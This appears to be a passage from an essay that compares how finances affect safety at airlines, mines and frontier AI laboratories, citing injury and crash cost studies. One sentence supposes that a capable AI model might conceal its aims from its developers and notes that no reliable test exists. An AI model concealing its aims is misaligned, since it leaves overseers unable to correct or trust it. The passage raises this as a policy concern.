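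Companies in these studies paid part of the cost of the harm they caused. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000. Research that Stamolampros cites found that a crash cost an airline about 1% of its stock market value, much less than the crash cost society. A frontier laboratory's worst harms could fall almost entirely on outsiders. If so, easing financial strain would improve safety less than it does in a factory, because even a rich laboratory would have too little reason to spend money on preventing those harms.

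Regulators can weaken the link between finances and safety, but they don't always remove it. Close inspection by regulators may explain why Rose found no clear effect at large airlines. But US mine operators broke more safety rules when metal prices rose, even though the law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine four times a year. Laboratories face fewer binding standards than either industry, so their safety work may depend more on their finances and their leaders' priorities.

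Airlines and mine operators also know how to spend extra money on safety. A mine can replace a steel cable with a safer synthetic one, and the cash from sister mines reduced injuries within one quarter. Laboratories have no equally reliable way to find out whether a capable model conceals its aims, so more money might pay for more tests without making the model much safer.

Laboratories can use cheaper compute to build models that are harder to control, whereas cheaper jet fuel doesn't make an aircraft harder to fly safely. Mines are a closer comparison than airlines, because producing more can mean digging deeper, where the ground is less stable. When metal prices rose, underground mines took on workers at twice the rate of surface mines, and their injuries also appeared to increase more.
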